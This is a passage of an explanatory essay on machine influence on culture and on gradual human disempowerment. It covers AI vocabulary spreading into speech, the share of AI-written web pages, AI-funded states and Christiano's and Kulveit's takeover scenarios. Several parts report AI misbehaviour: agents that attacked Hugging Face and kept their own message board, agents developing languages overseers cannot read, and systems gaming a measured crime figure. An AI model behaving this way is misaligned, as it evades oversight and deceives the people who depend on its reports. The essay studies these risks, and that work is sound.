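The full loop from machine to public to machine is therefore possible. It's less clear how much of Sydney's later appearances the loop explains. Language models learn from a lot of fiction about unstable machines, so a model might produce a similar character even if its training data never mentioned Bing Chat. A company could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without any text about Sydney, and counting how often each produces the character. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the harm so far has been small.

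### From the chatbot's vocabulary to people's

Vocabulary offers better evidence of machine habits passing to people, because researchers can count words. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, most famously "delve", far more than people did. The habit showed up first in scientific writing. Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had suddenly become more common than earlier trends predicted. They estimated that language models probably had a hand in at least 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports. An estimate of this size would result if a group of such words appeared in 23.5 percent of abstracts when it would normally appear in 10 percent. The true share could be higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without using any of the telltale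 words.

The same paper cites an estimate, based on 1.1 million scientific papers, that language models had modified 22 percent of the content in computer science and 9 percent in mathematics by September 2024. It also cites research showing that the models' training texts and basic design don't explain why they use "delve" so often, but that training on human ratings might. If so, the people paid to rate answers helped select the word before the models spread it.

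A scientist whose abstract contains "delve" may never say the word, so speech is a stricter test. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation, and the latest version of their study covers episodes up to April 2026. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a mix of words that it doesn't favour but that had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022. The gap that opened after the release is their estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

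Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared about 44 percent more often in science and technology podcasts than the comparison predicted (95 percent interval, 22 to 63 percent). The rise was a little over 30 percent in education and business podcasts and 9 percent in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. Yakura and colleagues found no such change when they repeated the analysis using various earlier dates as the release date.

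They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 players noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment took a single session, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

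The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15 percent below the comparison in science and technology and 35 percent below it in the general sample. By then people had learned to recognize the word as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. The fall below normal suggests that people were avoiding the word. A change in the models alone might only have returned its use to normal, especially since the words that ChatGPT uses less than people do didn't generally become rarer in speech. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, have stayed more common than before.

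People can therefore drop habits they picked up from a machine once they notice them, but may keep the rest. These data can't show whether people pick up anything more important than vocabulary in the same way, such as a habit of reasoning or a view of what counts as polite.

### How much of the web machines write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of AI text online. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the public web between January 2019 and August 2026. Programs that detect AI text sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss AI writing, so the researchers estimated both error rates from texts of known origin and from pages older than ChatGPT, and corrected for them. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage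 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) drew on the same archive, Common Crawl, but its figure is much lower. According to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*, Pew found significant signs of AI in 10 percent of English pages from July 2026. Pew counted only the pages that a single detector flagged and did not correct for those it missed. Missed pages alone would explain the gap only if the detector had missed more than half of all AI text, so the two teams probably differed in other ways too. The evidence only narrows the share of pages to somewhere between a tenth and a quarter.

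New pages contain much more AI text than old ones. Pew's figure for pages published since ChatGPT's release is 35 percent, based on the 10 to 15 percent of pages that carry a publication date. Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, put the share of new English articles written mainly by AI at 49.9 percent in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Graphite's share had been roughly level for five quarters, according to Visokay and colleagues. Even if it stays level, AI's share of the whole web can keep rising as new pages replace old ones.

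AI text is less common on the sites most central to the web, so people may encounter it less often than its overall share suggests. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. On the most central sites, such as the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text. On the least central, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, 27.5 percent did. Someone who did 90 percent of their reading on the most central sites and 10 percent on the least central would find AI text on about 13 percent of pages. The Next Web (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pew's data, with AI text on about 10 percent of .com pages but only 1 percent of university and government pages.

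A page that no human reads can still end up in the training data of the next language model. Culture can then pass from machine to machine without any person choosing it, although the companies that train models can filter the data. Some researchers feared that models trained on other models' output would become less varied, and hoped that human language would prevent this by supplying independent material. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer fully independent, because people have started to talk like the models.

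Whether AI has made writing more uniform is less certain than its critics suggest. Language models could plausibly have this effect, because they do best on what is common in their training data and worst on what is rare, which pulls their output towards the usual. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, a study of web pages from mid-2022 to mid-2025, found no statistically significant evidence that AI text had reduced stylistic diversity or factual accuracy, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026). This doesn't rule out an effect, and the AI share has grown since. But some kinds of web page, such as roofing contractors' pages, were probably already much alike before 2022, so AI may have had little variety to reduce there.

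Some phrasings have still become more common. Search Engine Journal reports that in Pew's sample, the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction rose from 0.87 to 2.36 uses per 10,000 words. Texts can pick up a few tics like this and stay as varied as before in most other respects, so counts of tics are weak evidence that writing has become more uniform overall.

### Culture among AI agents

The evidence so far involves people as speakers, readers or customers. Two papers from 2026 instead study culture that AI agents pass to one another. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents built on language models developed new languages while working together, and the languages differed between groups. Newcomers could learn some of these languages. Only fairly strong models could invent a language, but weaker ones could still learn one.

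*TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents in a simulated world where they could leave behind objects for others to find and use. The agents built institutions, wrote down norms, and reused and extended one another's work when they faced pressure from the environment, were limited in what each could think through alone, and could share objects that outlasted their makers. The result is interesting because human culture also accumulates by building on what others have left.

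These cultures have no human hosts, as in the last step of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But people designed the worlds and the tasks, and could end the simulations at any time. The practical worry in *GlossoGen* is that agents might develop a language that the people overseeing them can't read. Newcomers can learn such languages, which is somewhat reassuring because an overseer might train a model to translate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had set up their own message board, so communication that nobody planned already happens outside simulations, though a few days of messages fall far short of a culture.

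### Who is driving?

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that applies the machine-culture framework, calls AI "an active participant" in culture. Machines could produce most of a culture without driving it, so a count of AI-written pages is weak evidence of who does. Suppose a music service receives 1,000 new songs a week, 900 of them from machines, but people choose for themselves and four-fifths of their listening goes to the 100 songs made by people. Now suppose that people write all 1,000 songs, but a recommender system picks the 50 that anyone will ever come across. Machines have far more effect on which songs survive in the second case, even though they produce none of them.

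Most AI text is also written because a person asked for it, or set up the program that did, and pays for it expecting something in return. Readers can choose to stop reading it. Drawing on facts like these, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. A market price compresses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model similarly compresses a vast body of human writing. Someone who uses a chatbot to help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, adds that a technology is cultural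 when it changes how culture is transmitted.

This view is a useful corrective to talk of machines taking over culture. It fits chatbots as people mostly used them in early 2025, but it fits less well now. Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger wouldn't change this. Agents that break into another company's computers without being told to may have a poor grasp of truth, but they are hard to class with tools like the library catalogue.

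Even if the classification is right, it doesn't follow that people are in control. A market may be a technology for using human knowledge, but falling prices can still ruin a farmer who has no control over them. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a similar point in *AI as social technology*, describing markets and bureaucracies as often indifferent to individuals and sometimes harmful to them. In their view, "the Singularity began two centuries ago", with the Industrial Revolution. Their main disagreement with *Gradual Disempowerment* is over whether machines can replace the people inside these systems. Print needed readers and bureaucracies needed clerks, so the historical comparison is reassuring only as long as AI also needs people.

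It is also strange to look for control in culture, because nobody had it before. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites the linguist Rudi Keller's view that language change is the unintended result of many people's intentional acts. For example, no one decided that English should lose "thou". It makes more sense to ask, for one cultural variant at a time, whether people who come to dislike it can get rid of it.

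The podcast study and both experiments found evidence of machine influence, because people acted differently after encountering a machine than they otherwise would have. Evidence of machine control would be a variant that people know about, object to and try to stop, but that keeps spreading because machines go on producing it, passing it on and selecting it for one another. "Delve" does not meet this standard, since people dropped it soon after they noticed it. Sydney also falls short, at least in public products, although a prompt can easily bring the character back, which suggests that companies have suppressed it without removing it.

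A variant can also persist because a company wants it to. OpenAI could change how often hundreds of millions of people met a particular word by adjusting one model, without the users having any say. If users had objected and the company had refused to act, they would have lost some control over their language to the people who run OpenAI rather than to a machine. It would be machine control only if the variant also survived the owners' efforts to remove it.

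The test relies on people objecting. If machines have already changed what people like, nobody will object, and the culture will appear to be under human control. To address this, researchers could ask people what they would want to keep or reject before they start using a system, and compare them later with people who never used it. This comparison is getting harder to make. Yakura and colleagues could trace the word "delve" because, for about 18 months, millions of people used a single dominant model with conspicuous habits. People now use many models, and those who use none still listen to people who do.

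## How piecemeal replacement could remove human control

Even if machines don't change what people want, people could lose the means to act on their wishes. Strikes give workers leverage because employers need their work, and citizens can pressure a government that needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove these needs one job at a time, so that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without a machine seizing power or a sudden jump in AI capability.

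They call an AI system aligned to the extent that it does what people want, and they use the same word for institutions. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems shape people's future. At present they broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
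3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

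The argument depends mainly on the influence people have without trying. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or government run without people.

### What keeps an economy serving people

A café sells coffee because its customers can pay, and most of them can pay because they have jobs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of the economy for over a century. People also steer the economy deliberately when they boycott, strike, or refuse to work for companies they dislike. Strikes and refusals to work lose force if AI can do the work instead.

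Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the sum, but a person has to know which sum to do. AI might do both, and if it did most mental work more cheaply than people, displaced workers would have no obvious next job. Firms that insisted on human staff would lose business to firms that didn't. Training an accountant takes years, whereas copying a program takes only computing power, and the wage and safety rules that employers must follow for people have few equivalents for AI. Human skill can also decline before the machines are ready, because students avoid professions they think machines will take over and firms stop training people for them.

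Wages might rise for years before they collapse, so a government that watched them for signs of trouble might get no early warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. In the model, wages rise at first, presumably because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete.

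If people have little money, other companies could still buy what the machines make. The paper cites the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who describe a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because it is faster. A mine could sell metal to a chip factory, which sells chips to a data centre, whose AI designs better equipment for the mine. None of these companies needs a human customer. But each presumably has a human owner, at least at first, who wants something in return. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of why the owners' wishes would stop mattering.

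### A state that lives on AI profits

States have relied on their people for taxes, work and military service. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research arguing that this reliance pushed rulers to share power. A government has reason to build schools if it wants productive workers, and to extend political rights if it needs willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police.

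Suppose a country's government spends $100 billion a year and raises $80 billion of it by taxing people's wages and purchases. Over twenty years, AI takes over most paid work. The budget grows to $200 billion, but citizens now pay only $30 billion of it, and the other $170 billion comes from taxes on AI companies' profits.

At the start, a billion dollars spent on schools might have brought in $1.2 billion in later taxes, because educated people earn more. Twenty years later, it might bring in $300 million, while a power station for data centres brings in far more than it costs. A finance minister who thinks only about revenue would then cut school funding, even if she had no hostility towards children. A parent might still persuade her to spend the money, but only by appealing to her kindness or her fear of losing an election.

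Protest also costs the government less. A general strike that stopped all work for a month would once have cost it nearly $7 billion in taxes from citizens, about 7 percent of its budget, and closed most companies. After twenty years, the same strike would cost it $2.5 billion, just over 1 percent of its budget, and the data centres would keep running. Automating the police and the army would also leave fewer people who could refuse to break up a protest.

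Citizens could still vote throughout. But ministers might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, so electing a new government could change less than it used to. The government would also have strong reasons to please the companies that paid 85 percent of its budget. In Emerson's terms, it would now depend more on them and less on its voters.

The closest precedent is the rentier state, a government that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues note that people in such states tend to take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. However, Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive such revenue if they exist before it arrives. Today's democracies would also have their institutions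 in place before AI revenue arrived. But Norway's example is only partly encouraging, because oil added to the government's income without replacing the country's workers, judges or soldiers, and Norwegians still pay high taxes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which people receive 90 and spend as they like. Later its income is 1,000, and people receive 200, perhaps from shares or government payments. Their income has more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 90 percent to 20 percent. Official figures show excellent growth, but most of the economy now produces things for AI companies.

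In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get what they need even though the economy as a whole is rich. Relative disempowerment, in which people's share of income falls, can lead to this when something they need is in limited supply. Suppose people's incomes rise but their share of all income falls from 90 percent to 20. If people and AI companies all spend a tenth of their income on energy, and the amount of energy is fixed, people's share of the energy also falls from 90 percent to 20. They then have less than a quarter of the energy they used to have. In reality a growing economy would build more power stations, but land is harder to add, and people and machines would compete for both energy and land. Entertainment and medicines might still be cheap and plentiful, which could make the loss harder to recognize.

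The same distinction applies to the state. Relative disempowerment could reduce crime and improve public services while leaving citizens unable to influence the government. Under absolute disempowerment, laws become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI, and officials or their systems treat human involvement as a source of delay and security risks. The government then has little reason to keep its people free or even safe.

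### Why one institution may not rescue another

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, would prevent poverty for as long as the payments continued. It would also make citizens depend on the government for money. In the country described above, the government no longer needs its citizens' money, so if a region elected troublesome representatives, a ruling party could threaten to cut the region's payments, and the people there would have little to withhold in return. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the remedy protects people in the economy by making them rely more on a state that is itself under pressure.

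Other remedies have similar weaknesses. A government that protects people from machine-driven culture gains more power over what they may say and read. Giving voters more direct power over the government could help, but it also rewards whoever is best at manipulating voters. People have long used influence in one area to gain it in others. Tobacco companies, for example, spent their profits for decades on shaping both regulation and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could do the same, probably with much more money.

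This shows that the remedies are fragile, but not that they fail. A constitution could protect the payments, or citizens could own shares in AI companies, so that no minister could cut them off. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of important decisions, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more by evading a limit when it costs them more. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

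This could happen without misaligned AI. A bank's system could make exactly the loans its managers want, and a ministry's system could draft exactly the law the minister asked for, while the institutions around them gradually stopped needing people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, making every AI system obedient would not solve the problem.

### An accumulation of ordinary harms

In the argument so far, the economy and the state can work well, but not for people. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) considers what happens if they break down. She distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. On the decisive route, one superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. Her example is a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips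 takes over the world's resources to make more of them. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

Her "perfect storm" scenario, set in 2040, is also called MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, and riots follow. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and they can't restore order because years of disinformation have divided people so deeply. Regional conflicts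 grow into larger wars.

The scenario links social problems such as privacy loss, fraud and unemployment to extinction, which researchers usually treat as a separate debate with different experts. Kasirzadeh argues that the social problems can combine into an existential one, and that the sudden and gradual routes call for different precautions. She proposes that international bodies oversee the most advanced AI and that a network of regulators watch for harms building up across several sectors.

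This doesn't require misaligned AI either. Criminals, careless companies and governments that spy on their citizens could cause most of the damage using machines that follow instructions. But the scenario is less clearly a transfer of control, because after a collapse on this scale neither people nor machines would control much.

The argument is weakest on whether the damage would be permanent. Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Although the pandemic supports the claim that shocks spread fast, it is poor evidence that the damage would last, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019.

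### Getting what people can measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a quieter failure. He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, but not equally better at getting what they want. Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report 60 percent of them, so the police record 6,000. The mayor tells an AI system to reduce that number. Preventing 1,000 crimes would lower it to 5,400. Making the reporting form so tedious that only 40 percent of victims complete it would lower it to 4,000 without preventing any crimes. A system that searches widely for ways to lower the number will find this second method.

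Human officials already do this kind of thing, and *What failure looks like* describes early stages that resemble corporate lobbying or corruption. People could reasonably disagree about whether the machines' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders. Over time, human reasoning would no longer be able to compete with manipulation that keeps improving through trial and error, and humanity would end up "going out with a whimper". In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely dangers involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. A city in that world might have nobody left who could check whether crime had really fallen.

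Christiano's account adds an explanation of how people could lose control while every report they see is favorable. Unlike the other two accounts, it requires misaligned AI, though of a mild kind. In the comments on his essay, he said he was describing what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want. The systems in the first part of the essay pursue a poor substitute for human goals, but he thought people could probably still stop them from killing anyone.

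Christiano also wrote that the first part is misleading about time. He expected AI this dangerous to arrive only shortly before the singularity, so the period in which people lose control could look brief to an onlooker. He remarked that if machines had built a vast structure around the sun by 2050, few people would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought an outright takeover by machines might follow the loss of control within about a year. People would lose influence step by step, but the process could still be faster than many events that historians call sudden. His median expectation, however, was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

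### If AI is loyal to its users

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected in the discussion of Christiano's essay that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media that manipulates its users. If they had already lost the power to do that, he argued, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore thought partial human control was unlikely to last long.

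This objection is a serious problem for Christiano's account, in which better AI would help correct the flaws of worse AI. Such correction works only if people can check it, because a system with the wrong goal might also pursue that goal when designing its successor. The objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because loyal advice to each person separately can leave everyone worse off.

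Suppose a town has 100 shops, each with one clerk. Replacing the clerk saves a shop $50,000 a year, but the clerk then spends less in the town, which costs each of the 100 shops $1,000 in profit. An AI adviser loyal to one shopkeeper will tell her to replace her clerk, since she gains $49,000. Every other shopkeeper's adviser honestly recommends the same. Once all 100 shops do this, each has saved $50,000 but lost $100,000 because the clerks spend less. The clerks have lost their jobs, and their own loyal advisers can't restore the demand for their work.

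The advisers could also help the shopkeepers negotiate an agreement to keep their clerks, and make it easier to catch anyone who broke it. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include AI delegates and better tools for collective bargaining. Loyal AI would therefore help most where people can make binding agreements, which is difficult between rival companies and harder between rival states.

### Machines or their owners

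Critics also object that power would pass to a small group of humans rather than to machines. In the country that lives on AI profits, for example, the owners of the AI companies would have enormous influence over the government. As with the toll bridge, people's dependence would give the owners power for as long as they could easily change what their machines were for.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in this way, but they think a lot of power could also pass from people to AI systems. AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise closely, and an owner who insisted on approving every decision would lose business to one who didn't. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power through rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position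 and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The English aristocrats lost power to other people, who owned factories instead of land. Their example shows that today's owners might lose their position, but not that machines would take it. For machines to gain control, owners would have to delegate so much that they could no longer take decisions back or tell whether their systems were working in their interests. Competition could push owners to delegate this much, though a company that dominated its market would face less pressure than one with many rivals. Concentrated human power could therefore be an early stage in the shift to machine control, or it could last.

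Most citizens would lose control in either case, so the objection offers them little reassurance. But the difference between the cases affects what they could do about the loss. Courts can fine owners, parliaments can tax them and break up their companies, and owners eventually die. These legal measures work best while the owners still need other people's cooperation.

### Whether slow adoption gives enough time

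In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did, slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and a hospital or a court can't change its procedures each time a company releases a new model. If AI also takes decades to spread, people could use that time to write new laws, train for different jobs and find out which uses of AI cause trouble.

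This is a strong reply to anyone who expects people to lose control within a year or two. Kulveit and colleagues already assume steady progress without sudden jumps, so it doesn't directly contradict them. The disagreement is about what people would do with the extra time. Governments took decades to act on the link between smoking and disease, partly because tobacco companies spent that time resisting them.

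People could also lose skills quickly even if adoption is slow, since students may avoid a profession long before machines can take it over. Institutions would have to notice a problem before they could adapt to it. If wages rose for most of the transition, as in the simplified model, voters might see no reason to spend money to prevent a loss that hadn't yet reduced their pay.

### Resistance and the "social singularity"

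People may resist a gradual loss of control. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to another, and leave out feedback that counteracts change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. He thinks their accounts are therefore close to technological determinism, with society sliding towards catastrophe and hardly anyone opposing it.

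Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, points out that people have often organized to resist disruptive technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. AI threatens the jobs of many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organizing than the workers earlier machines displaced.

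He imagines one political camp of people whose income depends on AI companies, perhaps joined by people attached to AI companions, and another of people who have lost their work or their independence. An AI system that constantly tells people what to do might provoke what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. Conflict between the camps could slow the spread of AI, reverse it or set off something worse.

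Jedlička is right that neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh closely examines when resistance would succeed, but his claim that they count only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Both accounts include resistance, though it usually fails. Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length how people might use the state to protect their place in the economy, and explain why they think this could backfire. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and in one of her examples citizens resist surveillance, but their government responds with more of it.

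Whether resistance fails probably depends on when it happens. Screenwriters won limits on the use of AI while studios still needed their work. In a country that lives on AI profits, a general strike that would be a serious threat in the first year would be a minor expense by the twentieth. The Luddites are a discouraging precedent, since their direct effect was short-lived even though employers still needed many workers.

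Differences between countries are a stronger part of Jedlička's case. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence. But the European Union regulates AI more strictly and protects workers more strongly than the United States does, while China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. The same technology could therefore lead to different outcomes in each place, and people in one country could learn from another's mistakes.

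Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries which hold back will fall behind. If two economies start out equal and grow at 2 and 6 percent a year, the slower one will be less than half the size of the other after twenty years. Many countries live safely beside neighbours more than twice their size, but the gap would become dangerous if it kept widening for much longer or if the faster-growing country turned its wealth into weapons that the slower one could not defend against.

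Jedlička's most original idea is that expecting the technological singularity could cause a sudden break before the technology arrives. He calls this the social singularity. It resembles a bank run, in which a rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money, causing even a sound bank to fail. Similarly, if enough people believed that machines were about to take over, they might elect governments that banned advanced AI, and their belief would prevent the takeover. The belief could also help bring the singularity about, because governments that expect it may race to reach it first.

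The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or a delayed regulation wouldn't count. The term is still rather loose, since it covers both a ban and an arms race, and Jedlička says the timing and character of such a break are hard to predict. He presents his framework as a way to widen the range of futures people consider, not as a forecast.

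The idea is useful because it separates how fast AI develops from how fast politics changes. AI could improve and spread steadily for decades while public opinion shifted within a few months. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently without warning. A government that suppressed the unrest could end up stronger, especially if it no longer needed the people taking part.

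## How slow change can end in a sudden loss of control

Decades of steady change could end in sudden political unrest, and people could lose control of their institutions in a similar way. A gradual change in one thing can have an abrupt effect on another, so the gradual and sudden views may both be true of the same events. A sudden loss of control could come from machines that all make similar decisions, from skills that are hard to rebuild, or from systems that fail together.

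### When a fifth of the votes is enough

Machines that make 20 percent of the decisions may have much more than 20 percent of the control. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose showed in 1946 how this happens in majority votes. Suppose a parliament has 101 members. A bloc of w members always votes together, and each of the others votes as if tossing a coin. The bloc's side then wins with a probability of about Φ(w/√(101 − w)), where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

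| Members in the bloc | Chance that its side wins | Chance that its votes decide the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 5 | 70% | 39% |
| 10 | 85% | 71% |
| 20 | 99% | 97% |

The bloc does so well because random votes mostly cancel out. When 81 members toss coins, the winning side usually leads by no more than about nine votes, the square root of 81, and a bloc of 20 can easily overturn that lead. In larger bodies, an even smaller share is enough. Among 10,001 voters, a bloc of 200, or 2 percent, is on the winning side about 98 percent of the time. The last column of the table leaves out decisions that would have gone the bloc's way without it.

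Copies of one AI model could form a bloc without anyone planning it. Suppose that two more members each year start following the same model's advice on bills they have no time to read. The model's share of the votes rises in a straight line, but the side it recommends wins 85 percent of the time after five years and 99 percent after ten. The chance of winning never jumps, but anyone who judged the model's influence by its share of the votes would greatly overestimate how much time was left.

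The formula assumes that the other members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (Kirsch, 2007) examines what happens when voters influence one another or share a bias, for instance because many belong to the same church. If each of the other 81 members has a 60 percent chance of opposing the bloc of 20, the bloc wins only about two-thirds of the time. At 70 percent, it wins about 7 percent of the time. A bloc is therefore strongest on questions that divide other people or don't interest them much, which probably includes much of what governments do.

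Voters may also copy the majority. In Kirsch's model, the typical margin of victory among N voters grows in proportion to √N when the pull of the majority is weak, but in proportion to N once the pull passes a threshold. Among a million voters, the margin could be about a thousand votes in the first case and several hundred thousand in the second. If J is the strength of the pull and the threshold is at 1, a standard result for such models is that copying multiplies a small initial leaning by about 1/(1 − J). The leaning doubles when J is 0.5 and grows tenfold when J is 0.9. A chatbot that nudged everyone slightly in the same direction might therefore have little effect in one society and a large effect in another where people copied one another only somewhat more.

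Copies of a model won't necessarily vote together, either, because two members who give it opposite aims may get opposite advice. If a bloc does form, any 20 members who notice it can cancel it by voting together against it. The company that trains the model might also be able to change its advice, and the bloc would then add to the company's control.

### Cheaper to leave than to return

Lock-in can turn a smooth fall in price into an abrupt and lasting change. In a hypothetical example, human translators charge 100 for a job. Machine translation costs 150 in the first year and 10 less each year after that. Nobody uses it for the first five years, but in the sixth its price reaches 100 and the customers switch.

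Over the next decade the translators retire or lose their skills, and anyone who rebuilt a human service would have to charge 160. The machine's price can now climb back past 100, and no customer will return to human translators until it passes 160. At a machine price of 130, customers use human translators before the switch and the machine after it, so you can't tell from the price alone which they use. If customers differed in what they needed, they would switch at different times and the change would look smoother, but the machine's price would still have to rise above the level at which they switched before they went back.

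Researchers who study path dependence look at how past choices restrict later ones. Jedlička, drawing on the political scientist Paul Pierson, writes that lock-in often comes more from sunk costs, habits, the need to coordinate and sometimes small accidents than from technical superiority. His main example is the width of railway tracks, from the work of the economic historian Douglas Puffert. Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" with an act in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one become the standard.

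Railways also show that people can escape from lock-in if they act together. In 1886, railway companies in the American South converted about 11,500 miles of track to a new gauge over two days. A company that converted alone would have gained little, because its trains would no longer have fitted its neighbours' tracks. The companies agreed on a date and hired enough workers to move the rails.

With AI, the cost of leaving might keep growing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once AI-run operations set the pace of business, companies need still more AI to keep up, until nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. In the translation example, the 160 would become 200 and then 300. The argument is more convincing for work where speed decides who wins, such as trading shares, than for work such as running a school.

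### Models with a tipping point

Some systems have two stable states and can move abruptly from one to the other, a change ecologists call a critical transition. A shallow lake may stay clear for years while fertilizer washes into it, then quickly turn murky. Cutting the fertilizer back to its level just before the change doesn't make the water clear again. Several models published in 2026 suggest that human skill could behave like this when people delegate work to AI.

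*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) considers one person who does many similar tasks and gives some of them to an AI. Her skill on a scale from 0 to 1 is θ, the AI's skill is θₐ, and the share of tasks she delegates is p.

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, practice increases her skill and delegation lets it decay, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, she delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her, and κ sets how quickly she changes her habits.

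If p is fixed, her skill settles at the same level wherever it started. If p responds to performance, she almost always ends up with full skill and no delegation, or with no skill and full delegation. Suppose Δ is 2 and she and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5. She will lose her skill if she starts by delegating more than a third of her tasks, and reach full skill if she delegates less. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, that threshold falls below 11 percent. Two people with nearly the same habits can therefore end up in opposite states, and a better AI makes losing the skill more likely.

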